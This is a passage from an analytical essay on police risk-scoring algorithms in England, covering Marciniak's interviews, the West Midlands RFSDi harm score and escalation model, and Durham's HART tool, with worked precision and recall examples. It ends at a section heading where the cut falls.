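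Checking the flagged files also does not help officers find people the software missed. Take again the invented force whose software flags 80 people, 40 of whom offend, and misses another 60 who will. Suppose officers read all 80 files and take 25 people off the list, 20 who would not have offended and 5 who would. Of the 55 people left, 35 offend. Precision rises from 50% to 64%, which helps a team that is short of time, but recall falls from 40% to 35%. Even officers who never made a mistake could not raise recall above 40% by checking the list, because the other 60 people were never on it. Officers could identify those people only through other sources, such as a beat manager's knowledge or a worried colleague.

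One of Kaufmann's interviewees proposed a broader rule, that officers should redo the assessment if the computer shows a low risk and they think it is high, or the reverse. This would catch some scores that are too low as well as some that are too high. But officers would need to form a view of each person before seeing the score, and in Marciniak's force they usually come across an unfamiliar name because it is already at the top of a ranked list. The rule would also miss any mistake that the officer and the software both make.

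### How much the interviews can establish

Marciniak's interviews show that officers do not always follow the scores. Officers in at least one force have questioned a score, found a fault behind it and acted on what they found.

These accounts cannot show how often this happens. The article does not report how many names the chief inspector's team looked at in a typical month, how many files they opened or how many people they removed. Marciniak was also asking experienced officers about the role of their professional experience, and people tend to remember catching a mistake better than the many times they glanced at a list and moved on. He would have heard much the same stories whether the team checked every unfamiliar name or one in fifty.

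Other British evidence has a similar weakness. A participant in a study of police data analytics, quoted in ITPro's *UK police warn of bias in AI tools*, said that "officers often disagree with the algorithm", and that when people stop challenging it, they are putting their professional judgement aside. This fits Marciniak's account, but "often" is one person's impression. Karanasios (2026), in *Will AI tools make better police officers?*, reports from unpublished research with English forces that officers need to trust and mistrust a recommendation at the same time. This is sensible advice, but the article gives no figures for how many officers manage it.

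Officers may scrutinise a score without making better decisions. An officer who removes a name may be correcting an error or discarding a good warning, and can't tell which at the time. To find out, a force would have to compare what later happened to the people officers removed with what happened to those they kept. Babuta (2023), in *Behavioural Analytics in Policing*, a doctoral thesis based on interviews and a pilot in one of the UK's largest forces, found that the few published evaluations of such tools had concentrated almost entirely on statistical validity, and often left out whether the tools helped practitioners make reliable decisions about risk. The question was still open in August 2026, when the College of Policing's *AI-assisted risk assessment in investigative contexts* listed a master's project that treats the benefit of algorithmic help as an assumption that needs testing.

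The force that Marciniak studied may already hold some of the missing data. Its platform recorded how much each person used it, and some of his interviewees were on the resulting list of power users. If the platform also logs which case files people open, an analyst could count how often officers read the file of an unfamiliar person with a high score before acting, and check whether colleagues outside that list do so as often as the seven enthusiasts said they did.

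## Why do officers feel they must answer to the score?

Officers in the force that Marciniak studied are free to reject a score, but their colleagues and supervisors can see it too. If the person who was scored goes on to hurt somebody, a supervisor or an inquiry can ask why the police did nothing. Marciniak argues that officers anticipate this question, which makes the scores hard to ignore.

### Why officers trusted the scores

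The pressure depends on people believing the scores, because nobody would have to explain ignoring a number that everyone thought was worthless. The tasking coordinator welcomed the scores as a replacement for officers' "knee-jerk" assessments, and the chief inspector described them as "putting a little bit of science into that". Interviewees also recalled correct predictions, usually ones that had surprised them. These are weak evidence of accuracy, since people are more likely to remember a high score followed by a serious offence than one followed by nothing. People involved in creating the scores pointed to accuracy statistics and comparisons with manual ratings, but Marciniak does not give the figures.

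Officers trusted the scores in large part because they could open a case file and see recent, serious offences behind a high score. Such offences make a score plausible but don't show that it is right. In the invented records used earlier, the burglar with four recent offences scores 80, based on a 0.5 probability of reoffending. If the true probability were 0.25, the score should be 40, but the four burglaries would look just as convincing to an officer reading the file.

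Officers also mentioned similar tools elsewhere, including the Cambridge harm index and OGRS, a Home Office scale for predicting reoffending. These tools are a reasonable argument for scoring offenders in general, but their track record does not apply to the force's own scores, because the force had changed the Cambridge weights and combined harm with probability in its own way.

Interviewees were not very worried about bias. They said the force mostly acted on top offenders it already knew, and that its early interventions focused on support. An officer who believes a visit will help someone has less reason to question the score that prompted it.

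### A new thing to be blamed for

Officers with heavy workloads worried about missing a sign that someone's offending was getting worse, and the scores eased that worry. One offender manager valued the software for "bringing up people that we might not have seen before".

The chief inspector described a fear, created by the scores, that officers might attend an incident without knowing that the software showed a very high risk, and that someone would say afterwards, "It was there. Why didn't you do it?" Several interviewees recognised this danger. The chief inspector could excuse the officers who overlooked the younger brother's history in the files, but missing a high score on a screen is much harder to excuse.

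The chief inspector worried about a warning that nobody had read. That is a reason to look at every high score, but not necessarily to act on every one. An officer who has read the file and decided that the score is misleading can at least explain why they didn't act on it.

The fear has some basis in how the police service treats failures to act. *Operational risk, omissions and liability in policing* describes a rise in disciplinary cases for neglect of duty and the revival of misconduct in public office, a common-law offence that had lain dormant for 200 years. Hindsight gives officers more reason to worry. Suppose 200 people in a force's area have very high scores, and two of them commit a serious attack within a year. Before the attacks, officers cannot tell those two from the other 198. The people running a later inquiry start with the two attackers, see that both had high scores, and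 have no particular reason to look at the rest.

Official guidance is meant to protect reasonable decisions. According to the College of Policing's *Risk*, being willing to decide under uncertainty is a core requirement of the job, and nobody can guarantee a particular outcome. But the College also acknowledges that the media and the public tend to focus on decisions that turn out badly.

Marciniak does not report that the force had disciplined anyone for ignoring a score. The chief inspector described something that might happen, so the interviews are evidence of what officers expected, not of how the force would treat them.

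### Explaining a decision in a tasking meeting

The senior officers at tasking meetings have less direct contact with offenders and use the scores as a reference point. According to Marciniak, officers have to justify their decisions against the scores, especially when they ignore one. The chief inspector gave the example of a score that had risen because of "historical stuff", although nothing was happening now. The team could leave that person alone, because "at least we looked at it and made that decision".

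Following the scores is safer for officers, even when nobody has ordered them to, because departing from the scores takes more explaining. Suppose a team has ten names to consider and time for two. An officer who proposes the top two hardly needs to argue for them. One who proposes the second and the ninth has to explain why the first can wait, and will have to explain it again if the first person attacks somebody. If the ninth person attacks somebody instead, an officer who followed the ranking can point to it.

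Reviewing a score does not protect an officer who agrees with it but has nobody to send. If a team that has time to deal with only two people reads the third person's file and concludes that the danger is real, it can no longer say that it did not know and would have to say that it was too busy, which may be true but is much harder to admit.

### Callon, Douglas and Power

Marciniak draws on three scholars to explain why officers feel they must answer to the scores. He takes the term "obligatory passage point" from the sociologist Michel Callon, who used it in a 1986 study of the electric vehicle. The term means something that has become so useful to other people's aims that they must go through it to achieve them. For example, a family doctor is an obligatory passage point for patients who cannot see a specialist without a referral. In the English force, detectives, offender managers and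 neighbourhood teams all want officers' time, and using the scores has become part of how they ask for it.

The idea fits the tasking meetings well, but Marciniak overstates it when he writes that risk assessments cannot be produced without the scores. The neighbourhood sergeant made judgements about low-scoring street offenders and the rough sleeper without relying on a score, though an officer might have to mention the score when defending such a judgement to others. The chief inspector's example suggests that even in a meeting, officers only had to consider the score and could then reject it.

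In *Risk and Blame* (1992), the anthropologist Mary Douglas treats risk as the way modern societies decide whom to blame when something goes wrong. People then organise their work to avoid blame. The chief inspector's imagined accuser fits this account almost exactly. But blame avoidance should also make officers relax about people with low scores, because the score gives them an excuse if one of those people turns out to be dangerous. The sergeant did not relax about the street offenders. The sergeant may have feared blame from residents, who could complain about disorder whatever the software showed, or may have been concerned for the neighbourhood. There is not enough evidence in the interviews to tell these motives apart.

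Michael Power, who studies auditing, argued in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) that organisations replace professional judgement, which is easy to attack after a failure, with procedures they can defend. *Bias and error in risk assessment and management* (2021), a paper for prison and probation staff, warns that blame follows quickly when risk management fails, and says a defensible decision should rest partly on assessment tools.

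"At least we looked at it" is a good example of what Power had in mind. But in the English force, procedure had replaced only part of the judgement. Someone still had to read the file and decide that the offences were old and nothing new was happening. The force also had no procedure for choosing between several people who deserved attention at once. An officer could therefore show that the team had considered a score, but would find it harder to defend the team's choice.

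### Probation staff could change the answers

Probation officers, who supervise offenders in the community, had faced a similar problem years earlier. Hannah-Moffat, Maurutto and Turnbull (2009), in *Negotiated Risk*, interviewed 71 criminal justice professionals in Canada and found that staff liked risk tools partly because the tools seemed objective, which made decisions easier to defend to the public. Staff also used their discretion to soften effects they thought were discriminatory. Robinson (2003), in *Implementing OASys*, drew on a study of a Canadian risk questionnaire in two British probation areas. She argued that managers should treat staff's mixed feelings about such tools as a reasonable response to more technical work rather than dismiss them as resistance. According to Marciniak, both studies found that staff adjusted what they entered until the score matched their own judgement.

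Probation officers could change a score they disagreed with because many of the questions call for an opinion. OASys, the assessment system that probation and prison staff in England and Wales adopted, includes items on attitudes, such as hostility to the legal system, and scores answers from 0 to 2. Suppose a total of 24 or more on a questionnaire like this puts someone in the high-risk band. An officer who thinks a total of 25 is unfair can reconsider two answers and lower each from 2 to 1, which brings the total to 23. The finished form would not show that the officer disagreed with the original score.

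Police in the force Marciniak studied can only correct mistakes in the record. A high score that is accurate by the software's rules stays high even if an officer thinks it is misleading. The disagreement remains visible, and the officer has to explain it. This probably makes police scores harder to manipulate than probation scores, which an officer can lower to offset discrimination or raise out of prejudice.

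Staff can also raise a score to protect themselves. *Risk Analysis and the New Practitioner* reports a small pilot study of OASys assessments of mentally ill offenders in a large English city. One young man had severe depression and had attempted suicide. His probation officer left the depression out of the assessment, failed to notice that he was getting worse, and then "defensively inflated" his risk rating. The man missed appointments and received six months in custody. The study calls its conclusions conjectural, and a handful of files is too few to show how common this was. But the case shows that a cautious rating can protect an officer who has hardly examined the person.

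### The "golden view"

Other public bodies have created similar expectations by combining their records. In 2018, Dencik and colleagues interviewed 17 public sector workers and 10 people from civil society groups. A manager at Camden Council in London described getting "the golden view" of residents, a single picture of each person drawn from many databases. The council used its system to detect fraud by combining records of council tax, benefits, housing, library use and parking permits with data from schools and social services.

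Dencik and colleagues trace part of the demand for such systems to cases like those of Victoria Climbié and the toddler known as Baby P, who died after long-term abuse. Public agencies seemed to have failed to share or act on what they knew. This is a serious reason to connect databases, but once they are connected, people will judge the next failure by a higher standard, because an organisation that says it has a complete view of someone will struggle to argue later that it could not have known.

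Developers in Bristol said their system could count risk factors, such as domestic abuse or missed school, but not protective ones, such as a supportive wider family. A professional may therefore see reasons to intervene on the screen but have good reasons not to that appear nowhere in the data.

Dencik and colleagues also interviewed police in Avon and Somerset, where inspectors described the technology as "just a tool". But one complained that some people still treated following it as "what we must do". Those people may have feared blame, or they may have trusted the software more than their own judgement. Better training in statistics would do little to help an officer who follows a score out of fear, because that officer may already know the score is wrong.

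### What a recorded reason can prove

A working group of academics and police staff warns that officers may feel unable to depart from a risk score even when they have good reason, for instance because a gang is targeting the person being assessed (Kent, Fazel and colleagues, 2026, *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*). The group recommends that officers who depart from a score record an explicit justification, and that oversight committees monitor how often officers depart from scores and in which direction.

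A recorded reason is useful, but it doesn't show how carefully the officer read the file. An officer might write "Historical offences, nothing current, no action" after twenty minutes of reading, or after twenty seconds because they wanted protection from blame.

Supervisors could check some reasons against the data. In the invented records, the note would be false for the burglar, whose harm is all recent, but fair for the convicted murderer with a new shoplifting offence, whose harm is 99% old. Kent and colleagues also advise officers not to adjust for anything the tool already includes, because that counts the same fact twice. An officer who discounts an old murder risks such double counting, because the probability already reflects the time since the last offence. But the officer is also correcting for a harm score that never falls.

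Reading the whole file takes longer but reveals more. In the OASys pilot, a researcher spent over an hour on one woman's file, which covered 13 years, and found that her assessment mentioned neither a rape nor the domestic violence in her marriage. Another offender's assessment, written by a probation officer who already knew him, drew on old reports in detail.

Whether officers' decisions depart upwards or downwards from the scores may also indicate whether they are protecting themselves. Officers who assess scores carefully should find some too high and others too low, while those protecting themselves should mostly err towards caution. The Government of Canada's *Exploring inconsistencies between actuarial measures and final decisions* cites advice that 5% to 15% of final assessments should differ from the score, half upwards and half downwards. It reports that in practice, decisions that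 depart from scores tend to be more conservative and less predictive. But officers may also err towards caution because they sincerely think that missing a dangerous person is the worse mistake.

An experiment could separate the motives more directly. Researchers could give officers real case files, make some of the scores wrong, and tell only half the officers that a supervisor would read their reasons. Officers who examine the files properly should reject the wrong scores more often than the right ones, whether or not they expect a supervisor to check. If those who expected a check wrote longer reasons but rejected no more of the wrong scores, they probably wrote more to protect themselves.

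## When do officers set scores aside?

The officers in Marciniak's study felt they had to account for a high score even when they rejected it. West Midlands Police, the force for Birmingham and the surrounding area, tested a comparable tool from October 2021 to May 2022. Babuta (2022), in *Independent Report on the West Midlands Police RFSDi Harm Score*, found that none of the nine constables and sergeants who answered a survey used its scores regularly. Some had examined scores and disagreed with them, while others had hardly opened the software. Only the officers who examined the scores were using professional judgement in the way Marciniak describes.

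### A harm score and a forecast

The tool was a dashboard with two outputs. One was a harm score that the force calls RFSDi, for recency, frequency, severity, drugs and intelligence. It starts from the Cambridge index weights and gives offences less weight as they get older, which the harm score in Marciniak's force does not do. It also takes in details from intelligence reports, such as drug use or access to firearms, and then puts each person in a group, from "low" to "super high". During the trial, it covered only people whom police had charged or dealt with formally in another way, such as by caution.

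The other output was a forecast from a model built with XGBoost, a method that adds decision trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The model estimated the probability that someone in a lower harm group would move into the high or super-high group within two years, so a person could have a low harm score and a 90% probability of escalating. An officer can check the harm score against the person's record, but the forecast might be wrong. Babuta found that most users did not clearly distinguish the two outputs and had little to say about the forecast, even when he asked several times.

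West Midlands Police had good reason to want a way to rank offenders. According to its *Internal Evaluation of the RFSDi Harm Score and the Integrated Offender Management Model* (2022), the two trial areas, Dudley and Birmingham West, had 97,643 recorded offenders. Just over 80% were in the low group, but more than 5,000 were in the medium-high group or above. That was about 130 people in those higher groups for each of the areas' 39 offender-manager constables.

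### What officers told the independent evaluator

Babuta held interviews and focus groups in January 2022 with 15 people, including constables, sergeants, inspectors and data scientists. His survey drew 11 replies, nine from constables and sergeants and two from inspectors. The nine answered as follows:

| | Agreed | Neither | Disagreed | Strongly disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm score is useful | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
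| The predictive model is useful | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| The tool is better than the old software | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Both inspectors agreed with all three statements.

The constables and sergeants had practical complaints. One constable found 900 people with high scores in a single area and had no intention of going through them all. The dashboard labelled offences only as "acquisitive", so the constable could not pick out the burglars or robbers. Other officers found high scores for people who were in prison. Some offenders who worried them did not appear, because police had not charged them or because their offences were in another force's records. A sergeant finished the hour of online training "as confused as when I started", and one constable waited up to five minutes for a single person's details to load.

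Babuta cautions that nobody had verified the errors officers reported. One sergeant looked into a young person with a "super high" score and decided that he did not need the attention. The sergeant may have been right, or may have dismissed a good warning. Prisoners' scores are not clearly mistaken either, because a harm score describes past offending. Such a score can be correct but no help to a constable deciding whom to visit this week.

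The inspectors had been more involved in designing the tool, and Babuta suggests they also had more use for an overview of their area. One of them used the score to find offenders under 25, most of whom had no individual management plan. An inspector also said the force had "de-selected" many people based on the score, meaning it had stopped supervising them.

Using scores to decide whether to end someone's supervision is riskier than using them to find new names. The score left out offences still under investigation, so someone could have a low score while police suspected them of several new crimes. Babuta recommended that the force stop scoring people it already managed, so that a falsely low score could not lead officers to drop someone dangerous. The force objected that offender managers wanted to follow changes in those people's scores and compare unfamiliar names with familiar ones.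 The force could have kept these benefits while forbidding officers to end supervision because of a low score.

### Why the force's own evaluation was more favourable

The force's data laboratory, which had built the tool, carried out its own evaluation in autumn 2022. The evaluator worked there but had not helped develop the model. Managers supplied eight names, and the evaluator interviewed the five people who were available, two inspectors and three sergeants. All five saw some benefit in the tool. In Dudley, for instance, the local team did not know the man ranked third. He had committed 15 burglaries to steal car keys, all in other parts of the West Midlands, but he lived in Dudley and was the team's responsibility.

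The absence of constables explains only part of the difference from Babuta's findings, since the sergeants in his survey were negative too. The force acknowledges that managers' choices may have skewed the group and users may speak differently to someone from the development team.

Timing probably mattered too. Babuta conducted his interviews about three months into the trial, and the force conducted its own more than eight months later. One of the force's interviewees said the tool had not seemed up to date for the first six or seven months but had improved a lot since. The force also recorded a large, unexplained jump in the number of people classed as high harm in January 2022, the month of Babuta's interviews, and noted changes to the records system. Neither evaluation connects the jump with the constable's 900 names, but a temporary data fault could have lengthened that list.

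The software's logs are better evidence of use than either set of interviews. Of the 15 people with access, about seven opened the dashboard each month from May to August, usually about once a week, while the rest did not open it at all. Twelve people opened it in September, which may be partly because the evaluation interviews began on the 27th.

Both evaluations found that users wanted better filters and training, lacked information about suspects, and were unsure what the predictive model did. They differ most in their recommendations. Babuta found too little evidence to justify wider use, while the force pointed to a "demonstrable need" for a harm score and wanted to give the dashboard to every offender management unit. With 130 people for each constable, the need was real, but that does not show that this score met it. Neither evaluation measured whether offenders caused less harm in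 the areas that used the tool.

### Rejecting a score and not using it

A few officers did examine the scores. Besides the sergeant who questioned the "super high" rating, another sergeant compared the list with the people the team already managed and found none of them in the top groups. The second sergeant decided not to rely on the tool day to day, but to check it about once a month for unfamiliar names. This is sensible because the list could still include people the team didn't know about.

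Officers sometimes left scores unused without assessing them, as with the constable faced with 900 names or an officer who gives up while a page is loading. Other officers did not need the tool. Probation staff already used the OGRS reoffending scale to decide which people leaving prison should get the closest supervision. Courts and youth services largely determined which children a youth team worked with, and separate procedures covered sexual and violent offenders. The officers responsible for these groups used the harm score as a second opinion, if at all.

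Low use is therefore weak evidence that officers think independently. More of them would probably have used the dashboard if it had been quick and had listed the top 20 names for burglary. The trial cannot show whether they would then have checked each name carefully or just worked down the list.

Bad experiences encouraged some checking. One of the force's interviewees "got bitten" after compiling a list from the dashboard that turned out to include people in prison. The evaluation warned that officers who relied on the score without looking up current investigations could be embarrassed in meetings. By contrast, Marciniak's chief inspector feared blame for missing a high score. But checking used up time the tool was supposed to save, because officers had to leave the dashboard and search the main records system for each unfamiliar name.

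Earlier research in Avon and Somerset found a similar gap between having predictive models and using them. In her doctoral thesis, *Embedding and operationalising predictive analytics in policing*, Whittle (2018) studied three of the force's models through observation, interviews and an existing survey of police users. She concluded that the force still had work to do before the models were a formal part of operational policing. She recommended training, and also feeding the results of officers' actions back into the models.

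One specialist team there did have a procedure for deciding whether to intervene. Officers considered a suspect's exploitation score alongside other intelligence, then consulted an analyst, a researcher, a sergeant and partner agencies, according to IICSA's *Predictive analytics*, part of the national inquiry into child sexual abuse. Other tools in the area did not last, including child risk models that the authorities "quietly decommissioned" after years of use, according to The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects*.

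In 2023, Kearney, Hron and colleagues interviewed 40 Police Scotland staff, 15 of them operational officers, about how data science might change their work over the next five to ten years (*Beyond Use-Cases*, 2024). Hardly anyone wanted risk assessment tools, which they did not yet have. Officers feared pressure to follow an AI suggestion over their own judgement, more alerts than they could respond to, and having to explain a computer's mistake in court.

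These were expectations, since Police Scotland does not favour risk scores. How staff used their existing software is better evidence. They worked around it in one case mainly to save time, and in another because they had reason to think the system was wrong. Staff often looked people up in a database of vulnerable people because it was quicker than the crime database meant for the job, even though the results could be less relevant. One participant said emergency call handlers had found a new urgency category too broad, so they overrode the system and set priorities within the category by hand.

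### How well the escalation model predicted

The force's evaluation included performance figures for the predictive model that few of the model's users probably knew. The evaluation counted someone as flagged if the model gave them a probability of about 0.6 or higher.

| What the force checked | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Tests when it built the model | 73% | 96% |
| Everyone classed as high harm, September 2021 to April 2022 | 75% | 38% |
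| People who became high harm in the two months after the October 2021 forecast | 56% | 0.5% |

The last row matters most because the model was meant to find people before they became high harm. In that period, 345 people became high harm, and the model had flagged about 193 of them. If those 193 were 0.5% of everyone flagged, the model must have flagged roughly 39,000 people across the force.

The force reasonably argues that two months is too short a test for a two-year forecast, but a rough estimate suggests that a longer test would still have found many more false positives than correct warnings. If people kept escalating at the same rate for two years, about 4,140 would become high harm. If the model also kept catching 56% of them, it would have flagged some 2,300, or 6% of the 39,000.

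One screen in the evaluation lists 361 offenders under 25 in Aston, a ward of Birmingham, and the model gave 27 of them a higher probability of escalating. At a precision of 6%, one or two of the 27 would do so. Inspectors passed lists like this to neighbourhood teams, who compared them with their own lists. At a meeting in October 2022, the force proposed that neighbourhood officers should manage probably two or three people from these lists. The officers would have done most of the work of choosing those people.

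The constables and sergeants were therefore probably right not to rely on the model, but they had not discovered its weakness by testing its predictions. The force was already rebuilding the model, and early tests of the new version gave a precision of 98%. However, the original had reached 96% in testing before performing much worse in use.

### Should the score include people police never charged?

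Officers complained most persistently that the harm score ignored suspects. The force put its "positive outcome" rate, which includes charges and cautions, at 7.49% for house burglary and 8.96% for robbery. If each burglary independently had a 7.49% chance of a positive outcome, someone who committed ten would have a 46% chance that none counted towards the score. In practice, police often link several burglaries to one person at once, so the chances are not independent, but an active burglar could still be missing from the list.

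Accounts differ on who decided to leave suspects out. Babuta heard that the force had done so on the advice of its ethics committee, an independent group that reviews its data projects. But in November 2022 a force presenter told the West Midlands Police Ethics Committee that the force had built the score that way before the committee saw it. The presenter now wanted to add suspects, including people with no history of offending. Members were uneasy and asked for a clearer definition of "suspect".

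In *RFSDi/IOM Model* (2023), West Midlands Police replied that a suspect was someone investigators had identified through, for example, CCTV, forensic evidence or a witness, and that a mention in an intelligence report was not enough. The score would leave out anyone investigators had eliminated from an inquiry but keep people whose cases had ended for lack of evidence. The force gave the example of domestic abuse, where victims often withdraw their support and a man with a long record of allegations may never be charged. It also said that if it could not add suspects, it would return to an older, simpler score that already included them. A refusal by the committee would therefore not have stopped the force from scoring people it had never charged.

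A later paper, West Midlands Police's *Update for RFSDi Harm Score* (2024), reports that the change would increase the number of people covered by the score from about 332,000 to 854,300. The larger group would include suspects whom police had not yet interviewed and, on the paper's definitions, children too young to be prosecuted. The force argued that the change would not alter the nature of offender managers' work because they already looked up suspected offences by hand. That is true for people they are already considering, but a ranking can also draw their attention to someone no officer was considering, based on allegations that no court will ever test.

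The force also said that the share of people with high scores would fall. A smaller share of a much larger group can still be more people. For example, 2% of 332,000 is 6,640, while 1% of 854,300 is 8,543. At the committee's meeting in June 2024, a presenter said that the number of people with the highest scores would fall too, which would help with the long lists officers had complained about. The committee still asked the force to consider whether caseloads would grow.

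Members of the West Midlands Police Ethics Committee disagreed about scoring people who had not been charged, according to its minutes (2024). Several thought it conflicted with the presumption of innocence and could reinforce existing disparities. Others pointed to reviews of serious cases in which agencies had failed to consider all the information they held. The force replied that policing always involves acting before anyone is found guilty. Its existing score already did this, because people who have been charged are still legally innocent. A charge does at least mean that someone has judged the evidence strong enough to take to court.

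The force had little evidence on whether suspect data would improve the scores. It presented case studies in which the new score rose earlier than the old one. When a member asked how often this would happen, the presenter said it was hard to tell because each case took so much work to examine. Case studies of people who went on to cause harm also leave out suspects whose scores would have risen just as early but who did nothing further.

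Two members said they could not approve the change on ethical grounds. The committee asked the force to add a check so that officers could not consider anyone for offender management on suspect data alone, and to return with its proposal. The score was not on the agenda at either of the next two regular meetings (West Midlands Police Ethics Committee minutes, 2024 and 2025).

### What happened to the two outputs

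By June 2024 West Midlands Police had designed a new dashboard that showed the harm score without the predictive model. In a freedom of information response in December 2025, the force listed four predictive models in use, three of which forecast knife crime, vehicle theft and seasonal changes in crime. The offender escalation model was not on the list. The force may well still be using the harm score, which would not be listed because it is not a forecast.

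Allen's (2026) doctoral thesis, *To police the future, from data to deployment*, draws on 76 of the committee's meeting records, as well as interviews and earlier studies. Allen calls predictive policing "inherently fragile", and the escalation model fits that description. The force spent more than three years developing and testing the model, had to rebuild it after changes to the force's computer systems, and then left it out of the new dashboard.

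The fourth model on the list does score individuals. It estimates the probability that someone who has stalked or harassed another person will commit a high-harm crime, and a companion model does the same for victims. An inspector requested the work in February 2022, while the offender trial was still running, according to West Midlands Police's *Analysis of Stalking and Harassment Offenders to Predict Offending Patterns* (2022). In December 2024 the force told the ethics committee that the model had a precision of 54%, so 46 of every 100 people it flagged would be false positives. The committee's minutes give no figure for recall.

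The force wanted to use the stalking model as one of many factors in choosing which cases to send to meetings where local agencies discuss people at high risk of domestic abuse. The committee thought it was too early to judge the model and asked for a structured evaluation, including feedback from users. In its response a year later, the force listed the model as in use but did not mention an evaluation.

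## Who judges risk better, custody officers or the algorithm?

Officers in the West Midlands trial mostly left the predictive model alone, so the trial could not show whether their own forecasts would have been better. Durham Constabulary tested this directly. From September 2016, its custody officers predicted how people under arrest would behave over the next two years, and the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) made forecasts for the same people. In preliminary results from 2022, HART was right in 53.8% of cases and the officers in 52.2%. The gap is small, and the officers and HART were not really predicting the same thing.

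### How HART made a forecast

Durham developed HART with Geoffrey Barnes, a criminologist at the University of Cambridge, and started running it in 2016. The software forecast whether each arrested person would offend again within two years, and rated them high, moderate or low risk. High risk meant a new serious offence, such as murder, grievous bodily harm, robbery, or a sexual or firearms offence. Moderate risk meant only less serious offending, and low risk meant none. The force wanted the forecasts partly to choose people for Checkpoint, a programme that offered moderate-risk suspects help with the causes of their offending instead of prosecution.

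Urwin (2016), Durham's head of criminal justice, describes the method in her master's thesis, *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*. HART was a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. The developers used about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012, along with police records of what each person did over the following two years. The method has four steps:

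1. The program draws a random sample of the past cases.
2. It builds a decision tree from that sample, using a random selection of the 34 predictors.
3. It repeats this with new samples until it has 509 trees, all of them different.
4. When police arrest someone, each tree votes high, moderate or low, and the group with the most votes becomes the forecast.

A single tree can depend heavily on quirks in its sample, but with many different trees, a lot of the resulting mistakes cancel out. However, nobody can easily follow how the forest reaches a forecast. Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, put the number of decision points at over 4.2 million, or more than 8,000 per tree. A custody officer could not trace a high-risk forecast back to particular offences the way Marciniak's interviewees traced their scores.

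Most of the predictors described a person's offending history, such as their age at their first offence and the years since their latest one. Others covered age, gender, home area and the number of intelligence reports police held on the person. HART counted these reports regardless of quality, so a rumour counted as much as a good lead. In 2013, people in the low-risk group averaged about two reports each, compared with 71 in the high-risk group.

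HART rated one suspect in Urwin's case studies low risk by just two votes, with 198 for low, 196 for moderate and 115 for high. Police later arrested the suspect for grievous bodily harm and arson with intent to endanger life, but a court acquitted them. The case still counted as one of HART's most serious errors, because the developers measured reoffending by arrests rather than convictions. Urwin examined three errors of this kind, and none of the later arrests led to a conviction. Three cases are too few to generalise from, and some of these people may have been guilty. But HART was forecasting arrests, which are not quite the same as offences.

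### Why the developers accepted more false positives

Durham decided that the worst error was to forecast low risk for someone who then committed a serious offence, so the developers weighted that error more heavily than others. A common way to do this in a random forest is to give each tree a sample with a higher proportion of serious offenders than in real life, which makes the trees more likely to predict high risk.

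To illustrate the effect, suppose a model has sorted 300 people into three groups and must classify each group as high risk or not.

| Group | People | Will commit a serious offence | Flagged if both errors cost 1 | Flagged if a false negative costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 100 | 20 | No | Yes |
| C | 100 | 5 | No | No |

Only the decision about group B changes with the weight given to each type of error. Flagging the group produces 80 false positives, and not flagging it produces 20 false negatives. If both errors count equally, not flagging the group is better. If a false negative counts five times as much as a false positive, the 20 false negatives are equivalent to 100 false positives, so flagging is better.

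Across all three groups, penalising false negatives more heavily reduces them from 25 to 5 but raises false positives from 40 to 120. Recall rises from 71% to 94%, while precision falls from 60% to 40%. Overall accuracy, the share of all 300 people classified correctly, falls from 78% to 58%. A model that penalises one type of error more than the other can therefore have lower overall accuracy while doing what its developers wanted.

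Kent and colleagues call this a value judgement and argue that the right balance depends on what happens to the people flagged. In most of the forces described so far, a false positive meant a wasted visit or unwanted police attention. In Durham, people in the high-risk group were ineligible for Checkpoint, so a suspect wrongly placed in that group could lose the chance to avoid prosecution.

### How HART performed on new cases

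Urwin tested the model on all 14,882 custody events from 2013, none of which the developers had used to build it. She compared the forecasts with two years of arrest records. The table gives her results as rates per 1,000 cases.

| HART's forecast | Later arrest for a serious offence | Later arrest for a less serious offence only | No later arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 63 | 100 | 22 | 185 |
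| Moderate risk | 49 | 325 | 136 | 510 |
| Low risk | 7 | 58 | 240 | 305 |
| Total | 119 | 483 | 398 | 1,000 |

HART was right in 62.8% of cases. Its developers had estimated 68.5% by testing each of the model's decision trees on cases left out of that tree's sample. Some drop in accuracy is normal when a model is used on new data. A forecast of "moderate" for everyone would have been right 48% of the time.

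The drop was much larger for the most dangerous people. HART had rated 52.7% of those whom police later arrested for a serious offence as high risk, compared with 72.6% in the developers' estimate. The share of people rated high risk who were later arrested for a serious offence fell from 48.5% to 33.8%. As far as police knew, more than half of the people rated high risk went on to commit only less serious offences, so they were the moderate-risk people for whom Durham intended Checkpoint.

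Urwin points out that violent and sexual offences made up a growing share of recorded crime after 2013, so the model was forecasting for a different period from the one it had learned from. HART could not adjust to the change, because it was still using the same 509 trees, although Urwin argues that it did so by becoming more cautious. Overestimates of risk did increase more than underestimates. The error that Durham most wanted to avoid, a low-risk forecast for someone whom police later arrested for a serious offence, fell from 0.82% of cases in the developers' estimate to 0.73% in 2013. But the share of cases in which HART forecast moderate risk for someone who turned out to be high risk more than doubled, from 2.25% to 4.88%. As a result, HART made 2.2 false high-risk forecasts for every serious offender it placed in a lower group, down from 2.8.

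### What the "98%" measured

Barnes told the University of Cambridge that HART was "98% accurate at avoiding this most dangerous form of error". In 2017, the BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions* reported that low-risk forecasts were accurate 98% of the time and high-risk forecasts 88%. Urwin's results do not support the BBC's wording.

Police arrested 2.4% of the low-risk group for a serious offence within two years, which is where the 98% comes from. They arrested another 19% for something less serious, so a low-risk forecast was correct 78.6% of the time. Among everyone in custody in 2013, 88% had no later arrest for a serious offence, so a force that called every suspect low risk could have claimed 88% on the same measure. HART's low-risk group had a fifth of the average risk of a serious arrest, which is a useful result but a more modest one than "98%" suggests.

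The figure also leaves out the moderate-risk group. Of the 119 people per 1,000 who went on to a serious arrest, HART had rated seven low risk and 49 moderate risk. Moderate risk was the rating that made people eligible for an alternative to prosecution, so these 49 matter at least as much to the public as the seven.

The 88% figure for high-risk forecasts seems to be the share of the high-risk group whom police arrested again for any offence. The forecast was of a serious offence, and police later arrested only 34% of the group for one.

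### What the officers predicted

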